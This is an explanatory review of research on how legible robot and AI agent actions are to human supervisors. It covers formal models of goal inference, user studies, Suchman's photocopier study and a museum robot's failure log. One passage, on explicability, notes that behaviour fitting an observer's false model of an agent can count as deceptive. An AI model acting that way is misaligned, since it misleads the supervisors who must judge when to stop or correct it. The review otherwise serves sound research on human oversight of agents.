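# Legibility of AI agent actions to human supervisors in unanticipated situations

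## What is a legible action, and when is an agent outside its expected repertoire?

In research on robots and software agents, legibility is how quickly and correctly an observer can infer an agent's aim from its actions. An agent is a machine or program that selects its own actions within some task, such as a cart that carries medicines through a hospital or a language model that edits files on a programmer's computer. The people responsible for such agents have to tell what the agents are doing and why, which is hardest when a person or an event puts an agent in a situation nobody expected.

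In a hypothetical case, a delivery robot carries medicines between a pharmacy at one end of a hospital corridor and a ward at the other. When it is halfway to the ward, a visitor mistakes it for a general courier and puts a parcel for her father on its tray, which nobody had planned for. The robot stops, turns round and heads back towards the pharmacy. A nurse with a stop button is watching from the ward door. The robot may be taking the parcel to the pharmacy or going back for a missing item, or a sensor may have failed, and the nurse has a few seconds to decide whether to stop it.

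The nurse is the robot's *supervisor*, a person responsible for an agent's actions who can stop, correct or override it. The visitor is a *user*, a person the agent interacts with. One person can be both, like each of the 18 software practitioners interviewed in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026). They give tasks to coding agents and then decide whether to approve the agents' requests to run commands or change files. The distinction matters for the evidence because many experiments on how well people understand machines recruited teammates, end users or paid online volunteers, who would not have been accountable if the machine went wrong.

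The robot's turn came from its *policy*, the mapping from the situation an agent is in to the action it takes. The turn may be *fixed behaviour*, which somebody wrote in advance as a script, a rule set or a fixed sequence of steps, such as "if the load weighs more than the order, go back to the pharmacy". Or it may come from a *learned policy*, which developers obtain by training on data, demonstrations or rewards. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes learning from demonstrations, where paired examples of observation and action train a policy that then produces actions from current observations. A robot trained this way may contain no rule about parcels, but from the ward door its turn can look exactly the same as a scripted one.

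### Four properties that come apart

The terms for judging an agent's action come mostly from automated planning, the branch of AI that finds sequences of actions to reach a goal. In *Explicability?*, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) surveyed a literature in which "explicable", "legible", "predictable" and "transparent" had overlapping and sometimes conflicting meanings. They sorted the terms by what the observer is unsure of.

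If the nurse is unsure of the robot's goal, the relevant property is legibility. When the ward and the pharmacy are at opposite ends of the corridor and are the only possible destinations, the robot's turn shows her almost at once where it is going. She may still not know whether it is going there because of the parcel. An action is therefore legible with respect to a particular question about the agent. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) builds this into its definition by scoring legibility separately for whichever feature of the agent the observer is trying to learn.

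*Predictability* is how closely an agent's actions match what an observer who knows its aim would expect. Suppose a message tells the nurse that the robot is returning to the pharmacy. If the robot then stops twice and swings wide round an empty stretch of floor, its destination is still obvious but its movement is not what she expected. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, make the same point about abrupt replanning and jitter, which can violate expectations even when the goal is clear. Movement can also be predictable without revealing the goal. When the robot leaves its charging bay by a side passage that leads to both ends of the corridor, it moves just as anyone who knows its destination would expect, but nobody else can tell where it is going until it reaches the junction. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility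 and Predictability of Robot Motion*, defined both properties mathematically and argued that they often contradict each other. An exaggerated movement can reveal a goal early because it departs from the ordinary route.

*Explicability* is how well an agent's behaviour fits at least one model of the agent that the observer already holds, even if that model is false. Sreedharan and colleagues distinguish it from legibility, which requires the observer's belief to match the real agent. A nurse who has often watched the robot go back for forgotten items will find the turn ordinary. If the robot is in fact removing a parcel, she will misread the turn without being surprised by it. This combination is probably the one a supervisor should worry about most, since surprise would have made her look twice. Sreedharan and colleagues concede that such behaviour can count as deceptive, because it reinforces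 a false picture of the agent, though they add that one could call it a white lie.

Authors use these terms differently, especially "predictability". Chakraborti and colleagues call a plan predictable when, given the goal, there are few ways it could continue. Once the robot has passed the last side door, only the pharmacy lies ahead, and the nurse can say where it will be in a minute. She may still not understand why a loaded robot is going back at all, in which case the plan is, in the survey's terms, predictable but inexplicable. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026) uses "legibility" more broadly, applying it to whether an observer correctly reads a robot's explicit messages. Here the term has the narrower sense of inferring an aim from actions.

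All of these properties belong to behaviour, meaning one observed run of the policy. *Interpretability of the policy itself* is whether a person can understand the mapping, including what it would produce in situations that have not come up. One measure of this is *simulatability*, which is how well a person can predict a policy's actions from a description of it. The weight rule fits on one line, and a technician who has read it can predict what the robot will do with any parcel. The nurse has not read it, so she can't explain the robot's action even though the policy is interpretable. A learned policy may consist of millions of numerical parameters that nobody can interpret and still produce a turn so direct that everyone in the corridor sees where the robot is heading.

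### Outside whose expectations?

An agent's *expected repertoire* is a set of situations and responses. Whether a situation is unexpected depends on whether we define that set by the designer's list of cases, the training data, or what the supervisor has seen.

A designer's list is written down, at least in principle, and for fixed behaviour it determines whether the agent has a prepared response. If someone wrote the weight rule with stray objects in mind, the parcel is a planned case even though nobody has tried it.

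The boundary of the training data is harder to find because nobody specified it. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* treats the source and organisation of the data as central to how broadly a robot learns. A situation unlike that data is *out of distribution*. Training in simulation is a common cause. Zahedi and Kambhampati (2021), in *Human-AI Symbiosis*, describe "blind spots", systematic errors that arise because the agent may never have encountered some aspects of the real world.

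An agent's expected repertoire depends partly on what the supervisor has seen it do, so it differs between two nurses on the same ward and changes with every shift. Sreedharan and colleagues use the example of a floor manager who has watched an office robot at work and formed expectations about its usual tasks, without knowing for certain that the list is complete. Chakraborti and colleagues suspect that people need explicable behaviour less as they get used to an agent's quirks. They do not expect the need for legibility and predictability to decline in the same way, because someone who knows an agent perfectly well still has to coordinate with it.

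A situation can fall inside one of these boundaries and outside the other. If the manufacturer trained the robot on recordings from many hospitals where visitors often put things on trays, the turn is routine for the policy. But a nurse who started on Monday has never seen it, so she presses stop and the medicines sit in the corridor. In the opposite case, an experienced nurse sees flowers and bags on the tray every day, and the old robot always coped with them. Its replacement learned in a simulated corridor with no visitors. Nothing seems odd to her, yet the policy is out of distribution and its next action is unpredictable. The new nurse needs to be told what the robot does with parcels, which more training data would not do. The experienced nurse needs a warning, because more experience would not protect her and might make her slower to react.

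The designer's list can also differ from the training data. A designer may write in the manual that the robot returns to the pharmacy whenever it finds a foreign object on its tray, even though the policy's training examples contained no foreign objects. Finding one is then out of distribution for the policy, even though the designer planned for it.

### What the supervisor needs to know, and by when

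The most urgent use of legibility is deciding whether to intervene. Depending on the action, the supervisor may have only a few seconds. To decide, the nurse needs to know what the robot will do next and whether it will do harm, not why it turned. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that intent can become clear too late for coordination, and that a hesitating robot may be yielding, replanning or failing. Waiting for more evidence leaves less time to intervene and may not make the robot's behaviour any clearer. Chakraborti and colleagues note that a plan can start or stop making sense as further actions follow.

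Supervisors can partly prepare for these seconds in advance. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) is based on the idea that end users need not know what a learned policy would do in every state. In its user studies, people who saw how a robot acted in the states it treated as critical made better-informed decisions about whether to deploy it and when to take control. The participants represented end users, but deciding when to take control is a supervisor's task.

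Correcting the agent allows more time, since the correction is needed only before the next parcel arrives, which may be in an hour or in a month. It also requires more knowledge, because the technician has to know whether the robot turned because of the weight, the parcel's shape, or the visitor standing in its way. A technician who wrongly blames the visitor and makes the robot less sensitive to people in its path leaves the fault in place and adds a hazard. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning agents that take account of the people around them, observes that someone debugging a system is willing to learn how it represents its task, so an explanation for that person can be harder to follow than one for a lay observer.

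When the ward manager asks a week later why the medicines were late, it hardly matters how quickly someone could have understood the robot's action. The destination is also clear by then, since the robot ended up at the pharmacy, and Chakraborti and colleagues remark that the final state of a finished plan often reveals its goal. The manager still needs to know the reason for the turn, and the answer depends on what the system recorded at the time. If the delivery robot stored only its positions, nobody can later recover whether the weight or the visitor caused it to turn. For software agents, the main material is the *trace*, the record of an agent's plan, steps, tool calls and summaries that a person can see. A trace may include the agent's *written reasoning*, or chain of thought, which is the text a language model produces before it acts.

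Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners who oversee coding agents similarly set limits in advance, followed the work as it ran or reviewed it afterwards. They adjusted how closely they looked according to trust, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. To understand the agent's work, they relied mainly on what they could observe and review, such as outputs, file changes, logs and reasoning traces. They understood less clearly what the agent did out of view.

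### Rated and tested understanding

A hospital can ask its nurses how well they understand a robot, or it can test them. *Rated understanding* is how well people say they understand an agent, usually on a questionnaire scale. *Tested understanding* is how accurately they can predict what the agent will do or say what caused its behavior.

How predictable a system feels and how well people predict it can change independently. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed a scale for how predictable a system feels and used it with a program that classifies the sentiment of texts. Explanations changed how predictable people felt the program was, but not how accurately they predicted it. Added randomness made their predictions worse without lowering their ratings of its predictability. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found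 a similar gap among 200 people who predicted a simulated classifier's decisions from explanations of varying accuracy. Participants given the least accurate explanations were right 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, yet 37% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* warns that people may also be satisfied with a misleading explanation because it tells them what they want to hear.

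Ratings did, however, partly predict who would answer correctly in the study by Schuff and colleagues, and *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that people who wrote code with AI tools could generally judge how well they would do on questions about that code. But Baer and colleagues found a link between ratings and accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, and a supervisor in an unfamiliar situation usually cannot check whether they are. Both studies that found a gap between ratings and accuracy used classifiers, which take no actions. Some participants in *(Im)Paired Programming* did work with a coding agent, but they answered questions about the code, not about what the agent would do next. The size of the gap for people supervising an agent is therefore unknown, but the possibility of one is reason enough not to use a questionnaire in place of a test.

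The result also depends on the test, because people can predict a system's decisions without being able to name the rule behind them. Among participants in Baer and colleagues' study who had fully correct explanations, 23 predicted at least 80% of the decisions, but only 12 of those could name the rule. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) likewise reports that 8% of participants reached at least 80% accuracy with a mental model that had little or nothing to do with the algorithm's real objective. A prediction test may be enough to show that a nurse can decide when to press stop, but not that she could correct the robot or explain the delay. It also provides little evidence about parcels unless it includes some, since a nurse who believes that every return trip is for a forgotten item could pass a test that covers only ordinary deliveries.

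## How does an observer infer what an agent is doing, and when does the inference fail?

An observer who has seen only part of a movement has to infer its goal. Psychologists explain how people do this with the principle of rational action, which says that we assume an agent is moving efficiently towards some goal and look for the goal that would make its movement efficient. Dragan and colleagues turned this principle into a mathematical model that a robot can use to choose movements people will read correctly. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) derived the model in full in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* and tested it on several hundred people. The model's assumptions also help to explain why people misread behaviour that nobody planned for.

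### From part of a movement to a goal

Suppose the delivery robot has left its charging bay at point $S$ and reached point $Q$. The nurse is considering several goals the robot might have, and the model gives a probability for each.

The calculation starts with a cost, $C[\xi]$, which measures how inefficient the observer would consider a path $\xi$. Dragan and Srinivasa based the cost on squared speed in most of their examples, which makes a straight line to the goal the lowest-cost path. The observer expects low-cost paths but doesn't rule out others. A path's probability is proportional to $\exp(-C[\xi])$, so each extra unit of cost makes it about 2.7 times less likely.

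For each goal $G$, the observer compares the journey so far with the best journey the robot could have made to that goal. Let $V_G(S)$ be the lowest possible cost of getting from $S$ to $G$, and $V_G(Q)$ the lowest cost of getting there from $Q$. Then

$$P(G \mid \xi_{S\to Q}) = \frac{1}{Z}\;\frac{\exp\left(-C[\xi_{S\to Q}]-V_G(Q)\right)}{\exp\left(-V_G(S)\right)}\;P(G)$$

where $\xi_{S\to Q}$ is the part of the path the observer has seen, $P(G)$ is how probable the goal seemed before the robot moved, and $Z$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the robot is on the cheapest route to the ward, the fraction for the ward equals 1, and any detour from that route makes it smaller.

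A movement is more legible the sooner this probability rises for the true goal, $G^*$. The legibility score is therefore an average of that probability over the whole movement, with more weight on the beginning:

$$\text{Legibility}(\xi)=\frac{\int P(G^*\mid \xi_{S\to\xi(t)})\,f(t)\,dt}{\int f(t)\,dt}$$

Here $\xi(t)$ is the robot's position at time $t$, and $f(t)$ is the weight, for example $T-t$ in a movement that lasts $T$ seconds. The score is close to 1 when the goal is obvious almost immediately. Predictability is simpler, because an observer who already knows the goal expects the most efficient path to it. Dragan and Srinivasa score it as $\exp(-C[\xi])$.

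### Why legible movements exaggerate

Suppose a robot arm is reaching for the right-hand one of two bottles, and the most efficient path to either takes 10 units of effort, in made-up units. Partway along the direct path, the arm has used 4 units and needs 6 more to reach the right bottle or 6.5 to reach the left. The detour is 0 for the right bottle and 0.5 for the left, so an observer gives the right bottle a probability of only 0.62. Now suppose the arm swings out to the right instead. It has used 4.5 units and needs 6.3 more for the right bottle or 8 for the left. The detour is now 0.8 for the right bottle and 2.5 for the left, which raises the probability of the right bottle to 0.85. The total effort also rises, from 10 to 10.8, so the movement is less predictable.

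Dragan and Srinivasa's planner finds such paths by starting from the most efficient one and repeatedly adjusting it to raise the legibility score. They didn't program it to exaggerate, and how much it does so depends on the scene. Goals that are close together need more exaggeration, while the middle one of three goals allows none, since leaning to either side would suggest a neighbouring goal. Near an obstacle, the planner may take the robot closer to the obstacle than people expect in order to rule out another goal. That could be a bad tradeoff under supervision, because a nurse who sees the robot veer towards a wall may press stop before she has worked out where it is going.

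To test the model, Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online and showed them slowed-down videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a person. Each reached for one of two objects, either directly or with an exaggerated curve. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. Their scores, which combined speed and accuracy, averaged 6.75 for exaggerated movements and 5.73 for direct ones, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. Other participants drew the path they expected and then rated how well the video matched it. They rated direct movements 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale, but only for the dot and the person. Both effects were small, with the type of movement accounting for about 2% of the variation in scores. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2021) summarises a later experiment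 in which people had to act on the goal they predicted for a robot arm, and they preferred legible movements to predictable ones.

The formula does not limit how much the robot can exaggerate its movement. The cost of the movement so far, $C[\xi_{S\to Q}]$, is the same whichever goal the robot has, so it cancels out when $Z$ rescales the probabilities. Wasted movement therefore makes a goal less probable only if it penalizes another goal less. With two goals in the scene, the score keeps rising as the robot swings farther away from the wrong one.

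Dragan and Srinivasa suspected that if a robot exaggerated its motion too much, real people would stop comparing the goals and decide that it was broken or doing something else. In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), they proposed a *trust region*, which lets the planner exaggerate only while the cost of the whole path stays within a limit, $C[\xi]\le\beta$. They tested seven paths of the moving dot, from the direct one up to $\beta=320$, and analysed responses from 297 people. Legibility rose until $\beta=40$ and then levelled off. They had predicted a fall at high values of $\beta$ but found no significant one.

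This may be because the score captured little about the middle of the movement. At the highest limits, people answered either almost immediately or when the dot had nearly arrived. Dragan and Srinivasa then showed 90 people only the first half of the movement and asked for the goal and their confidence in it. Confidence, with wrong answers counted against it, was higher at $\beta=40$ than at $\beta=320$. People who saw the more extreme path also believed more strongly that the dot was heading for neither goal. The case for a trust region therefore rests mainly on this smaller follow-up. The limit of 40 applies to one dot and two goals, and Dragan and Srinivasa list finding the right limit for other situations as an unsolved problem.

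### Adding "none of these"

*A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) lets the observer conclude "neither goal", which the original formula does not allow. The observer holds several models of the agent, each of which may include its goals, its abilities and what it prefers to avoid. One additional model, $M^0$, represents the possibility that the agent fits none of the others. $M^0$ gives every possible behaviour the same small probability, as if the agent acted at random, and the observer considers it unlikely at first. While the agent behaves normally, $M^0$ hardly matters because some other model fits far better. When the agent does something extremely improbable under all the other models, $M^0$ can become the best explanation.

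Sreedharan and colleagues then derive explicability ($\mathcal{E}$), legibility ($\mathcal{L}$) and predictability ($\mathcal{P}$) from the same set of beliefs. Up to a scaling factor,

$$\mathcal{E}=\sum_{M\neq M^0}P(M\mid\tau)$$

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{\substack{M\neq M^0\\ \theta(M)=\theta(M^R)}}P(M\mid\tau)$$

$$\mathcal{P}=\sum_{M}P(\tau'\mid\tau,M)\,P(M\mid\tau)$$

where $\tau$ is the behaviour seen so far, $\tau'$ is what the agent will actually do next, $M^R$ is the true model of the agent, and $\theta$ is the feature the observer wants to know, such as the goal. Explicability is the probability that at least one of the observer's existing models is right. Legibility counts only those models that have the correct goal, so it can never be higher than explicability. Predictability averages the forecasts of all the models, weighted by how probable each now is.

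A calculation for the delivery robot, using numbers made up for illustration, shows the difference that $M^0$ makes. The nurse assigns a probability of 0.49 to the robot going to the ward, 0.49 to it going to the pharmacy, and 0.02 to "none of these". In one case the robot does something ordinary, such as moving towards the ward side of a junction. In the other it stops and lowers its tray to the floor, which it almost never does on a journey to either place. Each likelihood in the table is the probability of the action if the hypothesis were true.

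| Hypothesis | Before | Likelihood of ordinary action | Belief after ordinary action | Likelihood of odd action | Belief after odd action | Belief after odd action, without "none of these" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.0004 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Pharmacy | 0.49 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.0001 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| None of these | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 0.45 | n/a |

The observer's belief in each hypothesis is its starting probability times its likelihood, divided by the sum of those products for all the hypotheses. For the ward after the odd action, that is (0.49 × 0.0004) / 0.000445, or 0.44. If the robot is going to the ward, legibility is 0.75 after the ordinary action and 0.44 after the odd one, while explicability drops from almost 1 to 0.55. If the robot then drives straight to the ward door, which had probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.05 under the three hypotheses,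 predictability is 0.70 after the ordinary action and 0.43 after the odd one.

An observer who considers only the ward and the pharmacy makes a different mistake, becoming surer of the ward after an action that neither goal explains than after an ordinary one. The odd action is extremely unlikely under either goal, but it is four times as likely if the robot is going to the ward, so this observer gives the ward a probability of 0.80. After the ordinary action, the probability would have been only 0.75. If the robot then does something else just as odd, this observer gives the ward 0.94, while the nurse who allows for "none of these" gives that option 0.96.

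The result depends heavily on the starting value of 0.02. A nurse who started at 0.10 for "none of these" would reach 0.82 after the first odd action, and one who started at 0.002 would reach only 0.07. Months of uneventful deliveries would plausibly move a supervisor towards the lower figure, which would explain how experience could make her slower to react.

Sreedharan and colleagues tested whether people switch to "none of these". They showed online participants an office robot that might be fetching coffee or mail. In one version it took a long detour from which it could no longer reach the mail, so a formula with only those two goals would have given coffee as the answer. Of 30 participants, 27 said it was fetching neither. When the robot took a more sensible route, 28 of 31 correctly named coffee. But the instructions mentioned that the robot might have other tasks, and the pictures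 included a plant and a bin that could pass for other destinations. The result shows that people readily give up the explanations they were given when the setting suggests others, but a supervisor whose manual lists only two destinations may hold on to them for longer.

In a second test, 22 people compared the same kind of detour on two maps and rated it slightly more surprising on the map where the robot had more good routes (8.2 versus 7.6 on a scale from 0 to 10). So an odd action may look odder when the agent has passed up obvious alternatives.

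A supervisor who concludes "none of these" has learned that her picture of the agent is wrong, but she doesn't yet have a better one. That may be enough for her to decide to stop the robot. To correct the robot, she needs a new hypothesis, and Sreedharan and colleagues leave open how an agent would find out which hypothesis a person has formed.

### From goals to learned policies

Many learned policies have no final goal. A cleaning robot, for example, may earn reward for every patch of dirt it removes and never finish. *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior* (Persiani and Hellström, 2022) therefore replaces the list of goals with a list of policies, and calls a policy legible if an observer can tell it apart from the others the agent might be following.

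Their method works on an agent that has already finished training. Such an agent may choose its actions by their Q-values, where $Q_R(\pi_R,s,a)$ estimates the total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then continuing with policy $\pi_R$. Persiani and Hellström add a regularisation term, an adjustment that pulls the choice of action towards a desired property:

$$Q_{\text{leg}}(\pi_R,s,a)=Q_R(\pi_R,s,a)+\alpha\log P_R^H(\pi_R\mid a,s)$$

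$P_R^H(\pi_R\mid a,s)$ is the probability that a simulated observer, having seen action $a$ in state $s$, would assign to the agent's actual policy. If the observer is certain of that policy, the logarithm is zero and has no effect. If the action is just as typical of a rival policy, the logarithm is negative and the action becomes less attractive. The number $\alpha$ sets how much reward the agent will give up to avoid confusing the observer. The agent needs no retraining, because the term changes only how it picks among actions whose values it has already learned.

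Persiani and Hellström tried this on an agent moving through a simulated tunnel with obstacles and patches of four colours, where each policy earned reward on one colour. Without the extra term, the simulated observer gave the correct policy an average probability of 0.30, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing. With $\alpha=1$ the probability rose to 0.48, mainly because the agent now avoided patches that would have earned reward for another policy. The agent still collected 76% of the available reward on its own colour, down from 80%, but it hit an obstacle in 5% of runs, up from 1%. Raising $\alpha$ to 5 increased the probability only to 0.51 and the share of runs with a collision to 13%, a trade that would be unacceptable on a physical robot.

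No people took part. The simulated observer used the same network as the agent, so it knew exactly how each policy would act, whereas a nurse watching a learned policy does not. This observer also had no equivalent of $M^0$, so an action that is very unlikely under the agent's own policy can still look legible if it is even less likely under the other three. Methods that keep a policy close to what the user has already seen do not need a list of alternative policies.

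### How real observers differ from the model

In a more recent experiment, people had to work out what an agent had inferred about them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, studied robot arms that help people with motor impairments reach for objects. The person steers with a joystick while the arm guesses which object they want and helps them towards it. If two objects lie in nearly the same direction, the person can't tell from an efficient movement which one the arm has picked. Liu and colleagues made the arm favour movements that would be much more likely for its chosen object than for the most easily confused alternative. The arm scores movements one step at a time, so it can respond as the person moves the joystick.

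Liu and colleagues first had 20 people steer a dot on a screen towards one of two neighbouring targets, and paused each trial halfway to ask which target the system had inferred. People answered correctly in 54% of trials with ordinary assistance, 96% with moderately legible assistance and 99% with a stronger version. Their ratings of the collaboration rose from 4.25 to 7.00 out of 10 with the moderate version but no further with the stronger one, because some people found it too assertive. With a real robot arm, 15 participants used 27% less joystick effort but took 12% longer to complete the task. For safety reasons, the researchers did not pause the arm to ask questions, so only the screen experiment tested whether people understood what the system had inferred.

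Those participants could correct the system as it moved, so they were more like supervisors than people who watch videos are. But they always knew there were two targets. Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the system is confident and wrong. They acknowledge that legible, forceful assistance could then make the error easier to see but harder to override. A user who wanted a third object would presumably face this problem.

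The list of possible goals can also leave out what the observer needs to know. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had 45 people walk up and down a two-metre-wide hallway while a robot came towards them. One version of the robot made its destination as clear as possible, which in a hallway meant driving straight. The other three signalled which side they would pass on. Participants sped up and slowed down more abruptly with the first version than with the other three. They also rated it less competent than the two that adapted their passing side to the walker, 4.6 compared with about 5.7 on a nine-point scale. Their ratings of how quickly and accurately they could tell where the robot was going did not differ significantly between versions, perhaps because its destination was never in doubt.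 Someone walking towards a robot needs to know how to get past it. Neither kind of signal would help the nurse at the ward door, who needs to know whether the robot will do harm.

Two of the hallway robots also changed which side they passed on in response to the walker, but the original model treats the goal as fixed. If a goal changes halfway through a movement, evidence from the first half can mislead the observer about the second half.

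An inference that assumes the agent is efficient depends on what the observer thinks is efficient. After the odd result for HERB, Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more novices how they expected the robot to reach for the object, and each described a different movement. One thought the hand was too big and would knock over the other object, another that HERB would be more careful than a person, and a third that it could move only one joint at a time. The others imagined it grasping the bottle from above or pushing against the neighbouring object for support. No single cost function could have fitted all five, and a technician who knew HERB's joints would probably have expected a different movement again. A robot with a failed sensor may not be moving efficiently towards anything, but the original formula would still divide all the probability among the listed goals. Sreedharan and colleagues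 point out that people may forgive a detour if they know the robot is trying to communicate. The robot would then have to reason about what people believe about its reasoning.

Observers also rarely see everything. In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa calculated legibility from the path as the observer sees it. A swing to the right is almost invisible from the side, so their planner exaggerated upwards instead. For a simulated robot arm, people identified the goal correctly 20% of the time when the planner assumed an all-seeing observer and 44% when it used their actual viewpoint. The paper's illustrated example has two bottles, where guessing would be right half the time, so even the better movement was a poor guide. They suggest adding head and torso movements. When part of the route was out of sight, their planner exaggerated the visible part,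 and people in a separate test with a moving dot found the result easier to read. To do the same, a hospital robot would need information about where the nurse was standing and what blocked her view.

The observer may also be looking elsewhere. Goyal and colleagues model inattention by making the observer's beliefs about the robot's goal more uniform, until at the extreme every goal is equally probable whatever the robot does. In a second hallway study with 45 people, they found that legible movement still helped distracted walkers move smoothly, although the walkers' ratings did not consistently show it. Those walkers had a robot coming straight at them, whereas a supervisor watching several robots on a screen has less to draw her attention to one that starts behaving strangely.

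## How do systems with fixed behaviour fail when people do the unexpected?

Xerox once made photocopiers with more functions than its customers could use. Longer instructions risked overwhelming people, so the company tried an "expert help system", a program that guided the user through a job on a screen (Duguid, *On rereading*, 2013). For *Plans and Situated Actions* (published as a report in 1985 and a book in 1987), Suchman studied videotapes of people using the system for the first time, often in pairs so that they would talk about what they were doing. Nobody was supervising the copier, but the tapes show what a supervisor would have had to notice.

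The program first asked about the copying job, for example whether the original was bound. It used the answers to select a stored plan, then treated whatever the user did as a step in that plan. According to *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), the designers had reason to do this because people use a copier for a limited set of purposes, the steps have to come in a certain order, and a designer can specify what counts as completing each one.

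The plan for a bound original had six steps: set the control panel, raise the document handler, position the original and close the cover over it, make the machine ready, press Start, and print. Whenever a sensor detected a change, the program checked the last step first. If the requirements for that step were unmet, it went back to the earlier step that would meet them and displayed the instruction for it. One pair repeating a job had left the cover closed, so the program skipped straight to the instruction to press Start. The program kept no record of what people had done, though skipping ahead made it look as if it did, and it couldn't detect whether there was anything on the glass.

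Another pair wanted four copies of an unbound three-page document. Earlier copiers required people to place pages on the glass one at a time, but this one took a whole stack, and its screen displayed an instruction to put all the originals in the document handler. They put in only the first page. The sensor detected paper in the handler, which was all the copier's plan required, so the screen displayed the instruction to press Start. The copier made four copies of page one. "So it made four of the first?" one of them asked. She was looking at the screen, which correctly showed that the copies were ready, and she said "Okay".

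So far there had been no sign of trouble. She then took out page one, and the screen showed the instruction for collecting the copies. When she put in page two, the handler had paper in it again, so the screen went back to telling her to remove the original. She took this as a check on what she had just done and answered that she had moved the original and put in the second one. She was waiting for the copier to copy page two, but it could not continue until she emptied the handler.

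Suchman set out each episode in four columns: what the users did that the machine could not detect, what they did that it could detect, what it displayed, and the designers' reason for displaying it. A supervisor who had only the middle two columns would have thought the job had gone correctly, because paper was loaded, Start was pressed and four copies came out. The machine could not detect the question about "the first", but anyone in the room who knew the copier would have understood the mistake on hearing it. In a passage quoted in Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator*, Suchman later attributed the trouble to how little access the system had to what people were doing.

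The copier's program had one explanation for everything a user did, and it received too little evidence to contradict that explanation. An observer that considers only the listed goals, with no "none of these" option, has the same problem.

### Forcing, stalling, repeating and carrying on

When the copier accepted a single page as "all" the originals, it treated an unforeseen action as one it had a response for. A supervisor sees an ordinary response to an ordinary input. She can detect the failure only if she knows what the person wanted, which the machine usually doesn't record.

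Sometimes a scripted system has no response and *stalls*. The copier displayed nothing new until a sensor registered the last action on the current screen. One pair, told to take their copies from the output tray, took papers from the document handler instead. The unchanged display helped them, because after waiting 15 seconds they reread the instruction and found the right tray. Another pair wanted five copies of a bound document. They had made only the single loose master that the copier needed first, and didn't know that they still had to lower the document handler. When the display hadn't changed after 11 seconds, they concluded that they had to go through the whole procedure five times. A supervisor can easily notice that a machine has stopped, but can't tell from that alone whether it has finished, failed or is waiting for somebody.

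The copier could also repeat a step. Several users mistook a large hinged part, the Bound Document Aid, for the small cover inside it. When they closed the whole part, the copier returned to its starting state and displayed the instruction to open it. They opened it, reached the instruction to close the cover, and closed the whole part again. Suchman points out that a repeated instruction can mean "do this again for the next page" or "you did this wrong". Here the instruction reappeared only because the users had undone an earlier step. People in conversation do not repeat instructions for that reason, so her users had no ready interpretation for it. One pair took the old instruction for a new one and concluded that they must have closed the cover correctly. For a supervisor with a log, repetition is probably the easiest of these failures to find, since the same two screens alternate, but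 the log would not show which part the users had confused.

The system may also *carry on* as if nothing had happened. The copier's program went on to the next instruction whether its users were satisfied or confused. One pair who had asked for five copies got one, and while they discussed what had gone wrong, the screen told them how to remove the original. Nothing had gone wrong, since this was the master copy, but the display would have been the same if the copier had failed to make four of the copies. A supervisor has to watch the users to learn that they have stopped following the instructions, because the machine appears to be progressing smoothly.

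A system can also carry out its task correctly and fail on the next question. *Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots* (Axelsson, Reimann and colleagues, 2025) describes a supermarket robot that recommended wines. One customer accepted a recommendation and asked where the bottle was, but the robot could name only the general category. That left two shelves to search, and the customer gave up and chose a different wine. In a log that ended with the recommendation, this would look like a success. Axelsson and colleagues collected such episodes because research reports usually leave them out as outliers, so the collection shows that a failure occurs but not how often.

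### Three years in a museum

*In-the-Wild Failures in a Long-Term HRI Deployment*, by Del Duchetto, Kucukyilmaz and Hanheide, describes failures by Lindsey, a robot that gives tours of an archaeological museum in Lincoln, England. Lindsey started work in 2018 and had driven more than 1,300 kilometres by the time the paper was written. Between January 2019 and October 2022, the researchers recorded 11,325 failures, roughly 25 for each day of autonomous operation. Lindsey responded to these failures in fixed ways. For example, if it got stuck against an obstacle, it asked a visitor to drag it clear.

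| What happened | Failures | Someone helped | Robot recovered with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor ended the interaction early | 5,194 | no procedure | no procedure |
| Bumper registered a collision | 3,525 | 91% | 91% |
| Robot was stuck near an obstacle | 1,631 | 67% | 43% |
| Visitor walked away | 470 | no procedure | no procedure |
| Someone pressed the emergency button | 340 | 49% | 49% |
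| Robot lost track of its position | 121 | 32% | 6% |
| Robot was in an area that staff had closed | 44 | 34% | 0% |

Half of the failures came from visitors who ended the interaction or left. Many of them had presumably seen enough, so "failure" may be too strong a word for these cases. The paper gives the number of failures but not the number of tours, so readers can't tell from it how likely a tour was to go wrong.

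People resolved 72% of Lindsey's other failures, which were mechanical or navigational, and helped most when the robot's request was simple. After a collision, Lindsey locked its motors and asked for a slight push as a signal that it could continue, and visitors gave it one nine times out of ten. Del Duchetto and colleagues counted each push as a successful recovery because the motors started again. They did not report whether the visitor had checked that the way was clear.

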